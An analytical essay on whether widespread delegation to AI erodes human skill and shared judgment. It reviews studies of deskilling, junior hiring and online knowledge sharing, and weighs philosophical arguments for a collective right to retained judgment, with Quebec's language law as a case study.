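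Okumura and colleagues observed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI held steady. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience over three years, as Pedersen and colleagues note, and this could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence for premise 2 is therefore thin, at least for experienced people.

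### Learning with an assistant

In the long run, the shared capacity depends more on whether juniors who have AI from the start acquire the skill than on whether current experts keep it, because those experts will retire.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the trials. In one of the largest, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. Students given GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Those given a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had practised without AI.

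The harm can appear within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve of fifteen fraction problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. That group solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The comparison was slightly unfair to the AI group, because Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. In the second experiment they tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

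A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so the AI group had probably practised less or no longer felt like making an effort, and the fixed payment gave them little reason to. The participants who had asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had similar pretest scores, but they chose how to use the AI, so the people who wanted answers may have cared less about fractions in the first place.

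Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested conditions closer to those of a job. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library new to all of them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz straight afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need when they check an AI system's work. The group without AI had practised this skill during the tasks, because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

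How people used the assistant also seemed to matter a lot. Four programmers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and an immediate quiz can't show whether the difference lasted. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that need less prompting than the GPT-4o chat assistant in the study, and many programmers now use such agents.

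Longer studies have found both gains and losses. Fan reports a trial in which Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than the others. But in a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial with 968 people, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had participants practise empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

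So the design of the assistant matters, at least in these settings. This partly helps defenders of individual choice, because students no longer have to choose between using AI and learning. But Fan reports that in about 47% of almost 575,000 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant, students gave an instruction and took the output. Many students will choose answers over hints if both are available.

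In the largest study of ordinary behaviour, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions by US mathematics students on ALEKS, a learning platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating an on-screen graph, which a chatbot could not easily do. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. Fifth graders, who have less access to AI, showed no detectable change.

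To find out whether students had learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers from supervised tests, where students could not use AI. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have got an item right, a fall of that size would drop that to about 53%. The margin of error is wide, ranging from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

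Nobody recorded which students used AI, so students may have got worse at word problems for some other reason, such as weaker reading. Rismanchian and colleagues reply that the odds of a correct answer in unsupervised tests rose by 85%, which they consider inconsistent with any explanation based on the curriculum, the platform or the students. The rise is good evidence that students used AI in unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence about why they did worse in supervised ones, since students with poor reading skills could also use AI to cheat.

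Fan concludes that the evidence does not yet justify a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trials that can identify causes are small, and the datasets that cover millions of people rarely measure what people can do alone. Most of them also test schoolwork or short tasks, which are very different from deciding whom to screen for cancer.

Even so, these studies suggest that a hospital could keep all its training places and still produce doctors who had learned much less, if trainees practised with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a possible early case in competitive programming. Newer cohorts' practice habits are consistent with AI assistance, while established users' habits have not changed. This does not show that AI caused the shift. However, a test of today's experts would miss such a change because it appears only among newcomers.

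### Fewer jobs for beginners

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study junior jobs. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In their first version, a year earlier, the figure was 13%, according to AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025). In that version, employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed.

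The dataset is large, but AEI, an American think tank, notes that it overrepresents firms in the Northeast and fast-growing firms, and that almost 30% of workers are left out because their job titles weren't recorded. The comparison also starts in 2022, when the technology industry was still adjusting after the pandemic, so some of the apparent effect of AI may be the end of a hiring boom.

Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum (2025) compared firms directly, using the CVs of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, summarise the result as a sharp fall in junior employment at adopting firms. Most of the fall came from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more. But a firm that advertises these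 jobs may be reorganising for other reasons, and many firms use AI without advertising such jobs.

Danish evidence points the other way. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records, and found practically no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. An average over workers of all ages could hide a loss that falls only on beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard's later work, which Friebel and colleagues cite, does find early-career employment falling, but the firms that adopted AI mainly reorganised tasks and did not cut staff. If the adopters are not responsible for the decline, AI may not be its main cause.

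Remote work could also explain the decline in junior hiring. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that can be done from home, and remote work spread only a few years before chatbots did. It may also make juniors less worth hiring, because they learn less from colleagues they rarely see. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at a large company. Engineers who worked in the same building as their whole team got 22% more feedback on their code than those with distant teammates, and this advantage largely disappeared once the pandemic closed the offices. The study covers one firm and ended before the current decline in hiring, so it is stronger evidence that juniors learn less from distant colleagues than that remote work caused the decline.

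Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in 2025 that jobs suited to remote work did not fully explain the pattern they found. A sharper test would compare occupations equally exposed to AI that differ in how easily people can do them from home.

The reason beginners are disappearing makes little difference to premise 3, because the supply of future experts shrinks either way, but it greatly affects which remedy would work. If remote work is the cause, neither a tax on delegation nor a right that limited it would bring back many training places, and the tax would also make AI more expensive.

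A 19% gap in junior employment also need not lead to a 19% shortage of experts. Many juniors leave a profession before they become good at it, and firms that hire fewer juniors might choose better candidates or retain a larger share of them. Friebel and colleagues' model predicts that a hiring freeze can lead to a surge in hiring once firms run short of senior staff. But the absence of a shortage today is not reassuring. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that a junior software developer who started in 2025 is not expected to do senior work before 2030 to 2035, so a failure of training would only become visible then.

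### Questions that people no longer ask in public

Programmers pool their knowledge by posting questions and answers on the website Stack Overflow, so how much they post is one sign of the state of pooled knowledge. If a programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else sees the question or the answer.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back as well as beginners, and the quality of the remaining posts did not noticeably change, so the loss was not limited to the simplest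 or most repetitive questions.

The comparison may mislead because the comparison sites may already have been on a different trend. It also measures only posts, and knowledge can survive in manuals, open-source code or the AI systems themselves. If the answers are correct and easy to get, a programmer may be no worse off. The trouble would come with new problems, for which nobody has yet written down an answer that people or AI systems could learn from.

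Wikipedia's figures are even weaker evidence. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024, and blamed both generative AI and social media. Page views don't measure how many people contribute, though a site with fewer readers will probably recruit fewer editors. The MIT Stone Center calls the decline of both sites "suggestive evidence" that AI hinders collective knowledge-building, which seems about right.

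### Police who follow the score

The third part of the shared capacity is the institutions that can reopen a decision. Since 2007, Spain has used a computer system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner will suffer further violence. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and a statistical formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines what protection she gets. Officers can depart from the risk level, but the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported in a 2022 external audit that they kept it in about 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data and relied on public documents and interviews, so it could not check how accurate the risk levels were.

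The 95% could equally mean that the scores are good or that officers have stopped thinking, though critics often cite it as proof of the latter. Suppose two police stations each handle 1,000 cases, the system gets 50 wrong at each, and officers at both follow it 95% of the time. At the first station, officers study every case and change exactly the 50 wrong scores. At the second, they change 50 scores more or less at random, correcting two or three mistakes and spoiling about 47 sound assessments.

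Officers also have some influence over the score itself, because they fill in the questionnaire. An officer who thinks a woman is in great danger can answer doubtful questions in a way that raises the score, then accept the result. In that case the 95% figure would understate how much judgment the officer was using.

To tell whether officers follow the score for good reasons or because they have lost their own judgment, an auditor would have to know what they would have decided on their own. Some officers could record their assessment before seeing the score. If they were often wrong when they disagreed with it, following the score would be sensible. The auditor could also slip a few plainly mistaken scores into training exercises and count how many the officers caught. If they caught most of them, officers could follow the system 99% of the time without having lost their judgment.

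Delegation can also make it harder for schools to notice when people stop learning. Fan cites an Anthropic report in which educators handed the grading to AI in nearly half of their conversations about assessment. If students delegate their essays and teachers delegate the marking, grades could stay high for years even if neither group is exercising its own judgment.

### Whether anyone would choose the loss

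Premise 4 is the claim that no one would choose the overall result of this delegation. People's behaviour can't settle whether this is true. In a pilot for their trial, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. These people clearly wanted AI for themselves, but they might still have preferred a world in which nobody had it.

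Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth found a way to separate these two wishes in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), a study of social media. They offered American college students real money and asked them about two situations:

1. You deactivate your account for four weeks while everybody else keeps theirs. How much money would you want for that?
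2. You and the other participating students at your university all deactivate your accounts. How much would you want, or how much would you pay to make it happen?

Students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram while others kept using them. But they would pay $28 on average for everybody, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everybody to leave Instagram. Many of them used the apps mainly because being the only one without them would be worse. Bursztyn and his co-authors call this a collective trap.

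This is the pattern that premise 4 predicts for AI. It shows that such traps exist, but also that "no one would choose that result" is too strong. About a third of active TikTok users and about half of active Instagram users were better off with the app than they would have been if it did not exist. A rule that freed the others from the trap would have made these people worse off, like the 30 firms in the earlier example that got nothing from the shared capacity.

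The study is limited because its participants were all students and four weeks is too short for people to develop other ways of keeping in touch. The students' answers were also about their own university, not a world without the apps.

Nobody seems to have published the same experiment for delegation to AI. Running one would not be difficult. Researchers could ask students how much they would want to be paid to give up AI in their coursework for a term, first if they did so alone and then if their whole class did too. The invented figures below show how to interpret the answers.

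| Average student wants | To stop alone | For everyone to stop | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | $80 | $75 | Students like AI for its own sake |
| Class B | $80 | $20 | They use it partly to keep up, but still want it |
| Class C | $80 | −$15 | They would pay to be rid of it, so they are in a trap |

Only Class C supports premise 4. A large difference between the two amounts, as in Class B, shows that people put pressure on one another, but not that they regret the outcome.

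Even a result like Class C's might have little to do with how much students value judgment. If a university grades students against each other, each of them needs AI to keep up, and they might all be glad to stop because the contest would be fairer or less tiring, just as athletes might welcome a ban on doping. To find out whether students value the ability itself, the experiment would need a class in which grades do not depend on how other students do.

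Lack of information is a bigger obstacle. A student knows what it feels like to be the only one without Instagram, but few patients know what would happen if their country had no radiologists. If Grey and Segerie are right, people who lose judgment may not even notice. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some reason for optimism, because the programmers who worked without AI said they had learned more, and they were right. But nobody in that trial had tried both ways of working. When people are asked about a loss they don't understand, their answers may mostly reflect how much they like technology.

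The experiment could therefore give half of the participants a fair summary of the evidence first, including the cancers that AI finds and doctors miss. If the summary made little difference to the answers, they would deserve more weight. Many of those who would bear the loss could not take part, because they are young children or not yet born. If today's adults were happy with the trade, that would show that they were not in a trap, but not whether they were entitled to make the trade for the next generation.

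### Measurements that would settle it

Organisations mostly measure how well they do with AI, which tells them little about how they would manage without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's AI-assisted results on logic puzzles systematically overestimated what they could do alone afterwards. A hospital's excellent results with AI don't show whether it could cope without the system for a month, or even a morning.

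A hospital could test how well its staff work without the AI system by asking them to read 500 archived scans with confirmed diagnoses, at no risk to any patient. It would compare their accuracy with that of earlier years and with the AI system's. It could also mix in some false AI reports to see whether anyone objected. A fair test would also cover what happens after an error, including who has the authority to stop the system and how long it takes to find enough people to do the work. Repeating the test every year across many hospitals would measure the shared capacity much more directly than any study of individual doctors has.

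Such tests have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, a test needs about 820 examinations before and 820 after. A fall of only 2 points requires nearly 7,800 in each period, and more if some doctors are much better than others. A national register might notice a slow decline that a single hospital would miss, which is one practical reason to treat the monitoring as a public task.

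*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that existing studies are no substitute for a delayed test of whether people can still check an answer by themselves. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI. Together, delayed tests and crossover trials would show whether doctors stop concentrating when they expect help, which a few weeks of practice might cure, or lose skills that take years to rebuild. For juniors, Fan proposes randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback, and linking records of their AI use, with their consent, to independent tests of what they can do alone.

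Italy created an accidental experiment when it blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) examined the work of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less experienced programmers became faster and wrote better code after they lost access, while experienced ones got slightly slower at routine tasks. ChatGPT had been available for only four months and was much less capable than current systems. We would probably learn more from the same interruption today, particularly about organisations that have since built AI in throughout their work.

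The experiment with students would be a start on measuring preferences, but it would be better to ask the people who depend on the decisions. A researcher could apply Kahn's railway test to patients by asking whether they would pay a yearly tax to keep human judgment, if everyone else had to pay it too. The researcher would need to repeat the test for different kinds of decision, because people may well pay to keep human judgment in cancer screening and be glad to lose it in filling out tax returns.

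## Whether a collective right can bind the people who hold it

Almost everyone who might one day need a decision checked also hands decisions to AI systems. If all these people jointly hold a right to retained judgment, a member who delegates too much wrongs a group that includes herself. In *Group rights and shared interests*, Preda discusses Jones's objection to this idea. If the members jointly hold a right against one member, she partly holds a right against herself, which philosophers usually assume is impossible. Preda infers that a collective right of Raz's kind can bind only outsiders.

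The best-known argument for the assumption comes from Marcus Singer's *On Duties to Oneself* (1959). A lender can release a borrower from the duty to repay. If a person owed a duty to herself, she could likewise release herself whenever she wanted, and a duty she can cancel at will does not bind her.

This argument is weaker here than usual. A right to retained judgment would protect very little if individual members could waive it, so a single patient must not be able to cancel the duty, just as one of two joint owners cannot sell a house alone. But Raz defines a right as a reason for holding some *other* person to be under a duty, which still excludes a duty to oneself. Defenders therefore do better to change who owes the duty or who holds the right.

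### A duty to everyone else

Each member could owe the duty to all the others but not to herself. The others' interests will normally be enough to support it. In the earlier example, thirty million residents each had an interest worth €3 in a national team that cost €60 million a year. Without any one resident's interest, the rest still add up to €89,999,997.

Preda considers a similar idea for languages. A fairly large part of the Irish population speaks Irish reasonably well and has an interest in its survival, but most of these people speak English day to day. Those who do use Irish might claim a right that the rest use it too. Preda does not call this incoherent, but points out that the right would belong to some Irish speakers against others, rather than to Irish speakers as a group.

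Nearly everybody delegates some decisions and relies on other people's judgment for others, so nearly everybody would both owe the duty to retain judgment and be owed it. This is no odder than a hundred neighbours promising one another not to water their gardens during a drought, where each owes the promise to the other ninety-nine. Defenders of the collective right who accept this have to replace the single right that all the members share with as many rights as there are members, each held by a slightly different group, which is untidy but takes no protection away from anybody.

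A collective right cannot bind its own holders when the group is very small. Suppose two radiologists in a remote hospital depend on each other for second opinions. If each owes the duty only to the other, the duty rests on one person's interest. But Raz's third condition for a collective right is that no single member's interest is enough to justify the duty. So either each radiologist has an individual right against the other, or neither has a right.

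### A right held by the group itself

A tennis club can demand a higher subscription from all its members, including those who voted for the increase, because the club is a separate party from them. If a nation or a profession held the right to retained judgment as a corporate right, it could hold that right against its members in the same way. Preda thinks a group's right to govern itself must be corporate, because it includes a power to make rules for the members.

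But a group with its own standing also has its own interests, which can conflict with those of its members. Preda warns that in practice group rights often serve a group's more powerful members. Newman's service principle, that a group's claims must serve its members' interests, is a safeguard against this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that people's interests as members may sometimes matter more than their individual interests.

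Suppose a health service delays every routine report by a day so that juniors can read the scans first. Patients gain a supply of future doctors as members, but they wait longer as individuals. If the delay is harmless, the rule satisfies the service principle. If a few patients' cancers spread during that day, whether it does depends on how we read the principle. If the principle requires a rule to serve each member, the harm to those few patients is enough to defeat this one. If it requires a rule to serve only the members in general, the majority's interests can outweigh theirs, which is the danger that critics saw in adding up small interests.

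The easiest corporate holder to identify is a professional college, whose members chose to join. Marmor accepts that a golf club may expect its members to share the values that make golf enjoyable, as long as they joined freely and can leave easily. He doubts that academics are in that position, because someone whose life's work is research has few other places to do it. A radiologist with ten years of training is closer to the academic's position than the golfer's.

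Marmor also asks why a profession should be entitled to preserve whatever values it happens to hold. A college might have a claim that its members keep exercising judgment but no claim that they keep reading routine scans by eye.

### Duties on governments and employers

In Jones's example of the walkways, the pedestrians hold the right and the city authorities owe the duty, so no pedestrian has a right against herself. The same is true in the hospital example if patients hold the right and hospitals and the government owe the duties. A hospital's managers will need lung scans themselves, but the duty to train juniors falls on the hospital as an organisation, just as the duty to pay a minimum wage falls on the employer.

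This answers the objection for most of the hospital example. The eighty hospitals cut 160 training places between them, and they decide whether to keep a second-reading service and whether their contracts let them switch the AI system off. The government controls licences and much of the money. Patients would still pay for the training through taxes or insurance, and some would wait longer, but this would not put them under a duty to themselves, just as paying for a city's walkways does not put its residents under one.

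The answer works only if patients hold the right. In the game with a hundred firms, the firms shared the interest in human judgment, so if they held the right, each would be partly claiming against itself again. A self-employed doctor is also both a provider and a future patient, though it seems reasonable to say she owes the duty as a provider.

Employees are a less clear case. A radiologist who signs three hundred AI reports in a morning may be failing her employer or her licensing body, and either can hold her to the terms she accepted. But if her hospital gives her nine seconds per report, the hospital is mostly at fault.

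The remaining cases are people who delegate for themselves, such as a patient who asks a chatbot whether to have a biopsy, or a student who lets one write her essay. The programmers who stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow are another example, since no organisation had committed to supplying their posts. Duties on governments and employers would therefore protect trained people and working institutions much better than pooled knowledge or a widespread habit of questioning decisions. To cover those too, the right would have to require something of individuals, which raises moral objections as well as the conceptual one.

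### Internal restrictions and shared values

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections from internal restrictions. An external protection shields a cultural minority from the decisions of the larger society, for example by limiting the sale of the minority's land to outsiders. An internal restriction limits the group's own members, for example by punishing those who abandon its religion. Kymlicka supports many external protections and rejects most internal restrictions, because he thinks people must be free to question and revise their group's practices.

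Limits on delegation by members are internal restrictions in the broad sense. But Kymlicka objects to restrictions on basic civil and political liberties, and he notes that even liberal democracies make people pay taxes and serve on juries. A levy to train radiologists is closer to a tax. A rule forbidding voters to ask a chatbot about the candidates would restrict their freedom to seek information, so his objection would fully apply, even if the rule was meant to make them think for themselves.

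The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the worry about groups' rights over their members to groups that people did not choose and cannot easily leave. There is little objection when an anglers' association binds its members, who can resign. But people cannot resign from the group of those who may fall ill, so a defender of the right cannot tell those who dislike the limits to leave.

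Marmor objects that a right to a common good such as a culture would oblige people to value it. Minorities avoid this problem if they claim only money and schools from the state, but not, in his view, if they claim a right against their own members to the survival of their culture. A group may still use its resources to encourage a practice. He suggests that a minority would do better to subsidize education or recreation for members who follow its dress code than to impose the code by legal or social pressure. By that standard, a government could pay hospitals to teach or reward students for unaided work, but it could not require anyone to value human judgment.

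Marmor's objection applies to a right to live in a society that debates its decisions, but not to a right to independent checking. People can check an AI system's work without valuing the task. A radiologist who finds scans tedious can still notice that the system misses a certain kind of tumour. Marmor also accepts that people can have duties to do valuable things that they do not themselves value, and he sees no special difficulty in a right to a public good such as clean air.

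Réaume makes the stronger claim that willing participation cannot be a duty because nobody can compel it. Marmor replies that parents may have a duty to love their children although no court could enforce it. He is probably right about duties, but a regulator has to write rules that inspectors can enforce. It can require a radiologist to record her opinion before she sees the AI report, but it cannot ensure that she thinks about the scan.

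### When one delegation makes no noticeable difference

If a hospital stops training radiologists, the country gets two fewer new ones a year, which somebody could notice. But one patient taking a chatbot's advice makes nobody perceptibly worse off, so it is natural for her to ask why she should hold back.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the current to every victim. No single press makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse, but the presses together cause agony. Parfit thinks each torturer is clearly acting wrongly, and concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He also warns against ignoring effects because they are tiny for each person. In the game with a hundred firms, the tiny losses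 that one delegating firm imposes on the others add up to about three times what it saves.

Unlike the torturers, however, the patient has a good reason to act, because she wants advice and may have no other way to get it. Parfit's principle shows that she cannot dismiss her contribution to the loss as nothing, but it does not settle whether that contribution outweighs what she gains. It also gives her little reason to hold back once so many others have delegated that the capacity is gone whatever she does.

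Another reply appeals to thresholds. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that when many acts together do harm, some of them must make a difference, and that a person who doesn't know whether her act does should consider the chance that it does. Suppose a national second-reading service closes if fewer than 10,000 patients use it in a year, and its closure would do others €1 million of harm. If a patient thinks the number of other users is equally likely to be any of 5,000 figures around that limit, she has a one-in-5,000 chance of deciding whether the service stays open. On average, staying away then costs others €200, which may well be more than she saves.

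Mark Budolfson (2019) objects that real organisations have slack, which can make the chance far smaller than such calculations suggest. A ministry that had budgeted for the service until 2030 would not close it over one missing request. If the patient knows this, her expected effect may be close to zero. Whether she has a duty then depends on budget facts that most patients could not find out.

### Fair play

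Hart offered a way to explain such duties without measuring each person's effect. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), he argued that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. The political philosopher John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the duty applies only if the arrangement is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or taken advantage of its opportunities.

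The duty is owed to the people who have done their part, so it avoids the problem of a right against oneself. It fits the hospital example at the stage when eighty hospitals have stopped training. The other twenty produce 40 radiologists a year. If these spread evenly across the hundred hospitals, the eighty hire 32 of them without having trained any. The twenty therefore have a complaint that they could not make if they had stopped too. The eighty could answer that complaint by paying for the training instead of providing it.

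Nozick's objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* concerns benefits that people receive without asking. He imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to broadcast music, news and amusing stories. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up the day, because nobody asked you and you might have preferred to have neither the entertainment nor the work.

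His objection is weak in the case of a hospital that recruits radiologists, because the hospital has sought the benefit. It is much stronger for patients, who receive the assurance that somebody can catch a systematic error whether they want it or not, as the neighbours receive the music. George Klosko, who defends the principle of fairness, replies that receiving a benefit can be enough to create an obligation if the benefit is indispensable to an acceptable life, as defence against invasion is. Protection from undetected medical errors might qualify, but one more person asking questions on Stack Overflow probably would not.

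Hart's principle also requires a joint enterprise with rules. If the twenty hospitals train juniors only because they always have, or because their professors like teaching, they have not restricted their freedom under a common rule. The other hospitals may then owe them nothing. An association of hospitals with agreed training quotas would make the duty much clearer. But fair play cannot require anyone to found that association, and the duty ends if the last member leaves.

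### Authority without a collective right

Raz's theory of authority explains how a rule can bind the people it benefits without any collective right. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he argues that a person normally has authority over someone who would do better at following the reasons that already apply to her by obeying than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The directive then replaces her own weighing of those reasons, rather than being one more consideration for her to weigh.

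The earlier example of an assurance game, in which hospitals cover for one another, shows how this works. Suppose a regulator orders every hospital to keep enough radiologists to do so, and each expects the others to obey. Each hospital can then get the mutual cover it already had reason to want. The order binds the hospitals because it helps them get that cover, so a regulator whom nobody obeyed would have no authority over them on this ground.

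Training is a harder case because it looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But besides its own savings, a hospital has reason to care about patients elsewhere and to want a general restraint that it cannot bring about alone. Raz thinks it counts in favour of an authority that it can achieve what individuals have reason to achieve but cannot achieve themselves. The regulator's order can therefore bind the hospital, even though the hospital would do better financially if it disobeyed and wasn't caught.

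On this theory, authority can also vary from person to person. Raz thinks an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because she would do no better by deferring to it. Similarly, a rural clinic that never had a radiologist might have no reason to follow a training rule, although the government would claim authority over it. Raz accepts that governments often claim more authority than they have.

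The regulator has to know more than the hospitals about how much training the country needs, or at least be better placed to coordinate them. If it has lost its own experts and relies on an AI system that nobody can check, it may coordinate the hospitals around the wrong amount of training. So part of the case for its authority depends on the human judgment it is supposed to protect.

Raz made a further limit explicit in later work. On some matters, such as choosing a spouse, it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Defenders of individual choice will say the same about deciding whose advice to trust. That seems plausible for a patient considering a biopsy, but much less so for a hospital planning its budget.

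### Quebec's language law

The Canadian province of Quebec has restricted individual choices to protect French, the language its majority shares. Around 1970, a French-speaking family in Montreal had good reason to consider an English school, since English was the main language of the continent and of many well-paid jobs. Each child who switched made little difference to French. But if enough French-speaking families and immigrants chose English schools, French might decline to a point that few of them wanted.

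A 1969 law confirmed parents' legal freedom to choose between French and English schooling. In 1974, Quebec limited English schooling to children who could pass a language test, which proved difficult to administer. The Charter of the French Language replaced that system in 1977. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Quebec Language Policy*, the charter aimed to let French-speaking Quebecers live and assert themselves in French. It required most children to attend school in French, with exceptions mainly for those whose parents or siblings had gone to English schools.

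Eight families challenged the restriction before the Supreme Court of Canada in *Gosselin (Tutor of) v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2005). Most of the parents had been born in Quebec and educated there in French, so they belonged to the majority the law was meant to protect. They argued that admitting some children to publicly funded English schools but not theirs violated their right to equality. The Court unanimously dismissed the appeal.

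The Canadian constitution gives linguistic minorities a right to schooling in their own language, which means English in Quebec and French elsewhere. The parents were not in Quebec's English-speaking minority, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that they could not use equality to rewrite a constitutional compromise made for that minority. The judges added that minority schools should not undermine the majority's desire to protect French. They treated protecting French as a legitimate aim of the legislature and did not say that French speakers had a joint right against one another, although the result looks like a court enforcing such a right.

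The case therefore supports Raz's account of authority better than it supports a collective right against members. An elected legislature made a rule, and the rule bound people who would have chosen otherwise. Individual rights limited what the legislature could do. In 1984, the Supreme Court of Canada found the law's exceptions too narrow because they excluded children whose parents had attended English schools in other provinces. In 2009, it struck down another part of the law, which had stopped families from using time at an unsubsidised private English school to qualify for a public one.

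### What happened to enrolment

*Decline of Enrolment in Quebec's English-Language School Sector* (Ciamarra and Lamarre, 2021) has the most complete figures, which cover public and private schools. The last row follows from the other two.

| | 1971–72 | 2019–20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in English-language schools | 256,251 | 99,042 | −61.3% |
| Pupils in French-language schools | 1,378,788 | 981,905 | −28.8% |
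| English-language schools' share | 15.7% | 9.2% | −6.5 points |

The change was greatest among children whose first language was neither English nor French, most of them from immigrant families. In 1971, 85.4% of those in public education attended English schools, and by 2012, 12.5% did. In 2021, 92.3% of such children were in French schools, according to figures from Quebec's language office reported by Global News.

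The law cannot explain the whole decline. Ciamarra and Lamarre also point to English-speaking families who left the province and to others who chose French schools because they wanted their children to be bilingual or lived too far from an English school. The share of English-speaking children in French schools rose from 18.4% in 2000 to 31.9% in 2021, according to Global News, though the law allowed most of them to attend English schools. One possible reason is that the law had made French more useful, which gave even people it did not bind more reason to learn it. In an assurance game, a rule can have this effect by changing what people expect one another to do.

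It is less clear how much the law changed the behaviour of French-speaking families. A witness whose parliamentary testimony appears on openparliament.ca estimated that about 30,000 children from these families attended English schools in the 1970s, equal to only about 2% of the number then in French schools. This rough estimate suggests that the law changed far more for immigrants than for the people whose language it protected, which makes Quebec a weaker example of a group successfully restraining its own members than it first appears.

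Some of the harm also fell on people outside the majority. In *Evaluating the impact of Bill 101 on the English-speaking communities of Quebec*, Bourhis (2019) credits the language laws with keeping French speakers at close to 80% of the population and ensuring that 95% of residents know French. He also finds that the laws contributed to a fall in the share of native English speakers, from 13% in 1971 to 7.5% in 2016. A defender of the law must also show that it met Newman's condition about the well-being of outsiders.

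### Where delegation to AI is different

Officials can tell from a school's register whether a child attends in French or English. They cannot easily tell whether a doctor has formed her own opinion before accepting an AI system's, and they could not find out what patients ask chatbots at home without spying on them. A rule like Quebec's would work for training places and staffing, which hospitals record anyway, but it would work badly for the individual delegation that duties on governments and employers don't cover.

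The restrictions also differ in what they take away. A child who goes to school in French still learns mathematics and history, and can learn English as a second language. A patient whose hospital is barred from using the better system could die of a tumour that the system would have found. The majority has more right to ask its members to give up a convenience or an advantage than to accept a danger.

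Quebecers value French partly because it is theirs, and most would still mind losing it even if they had a perfect translation device. Few patients feel that way about doctors' ability to read scans by eye, though they may want to keep deciding for themselves what medicine should aim for.

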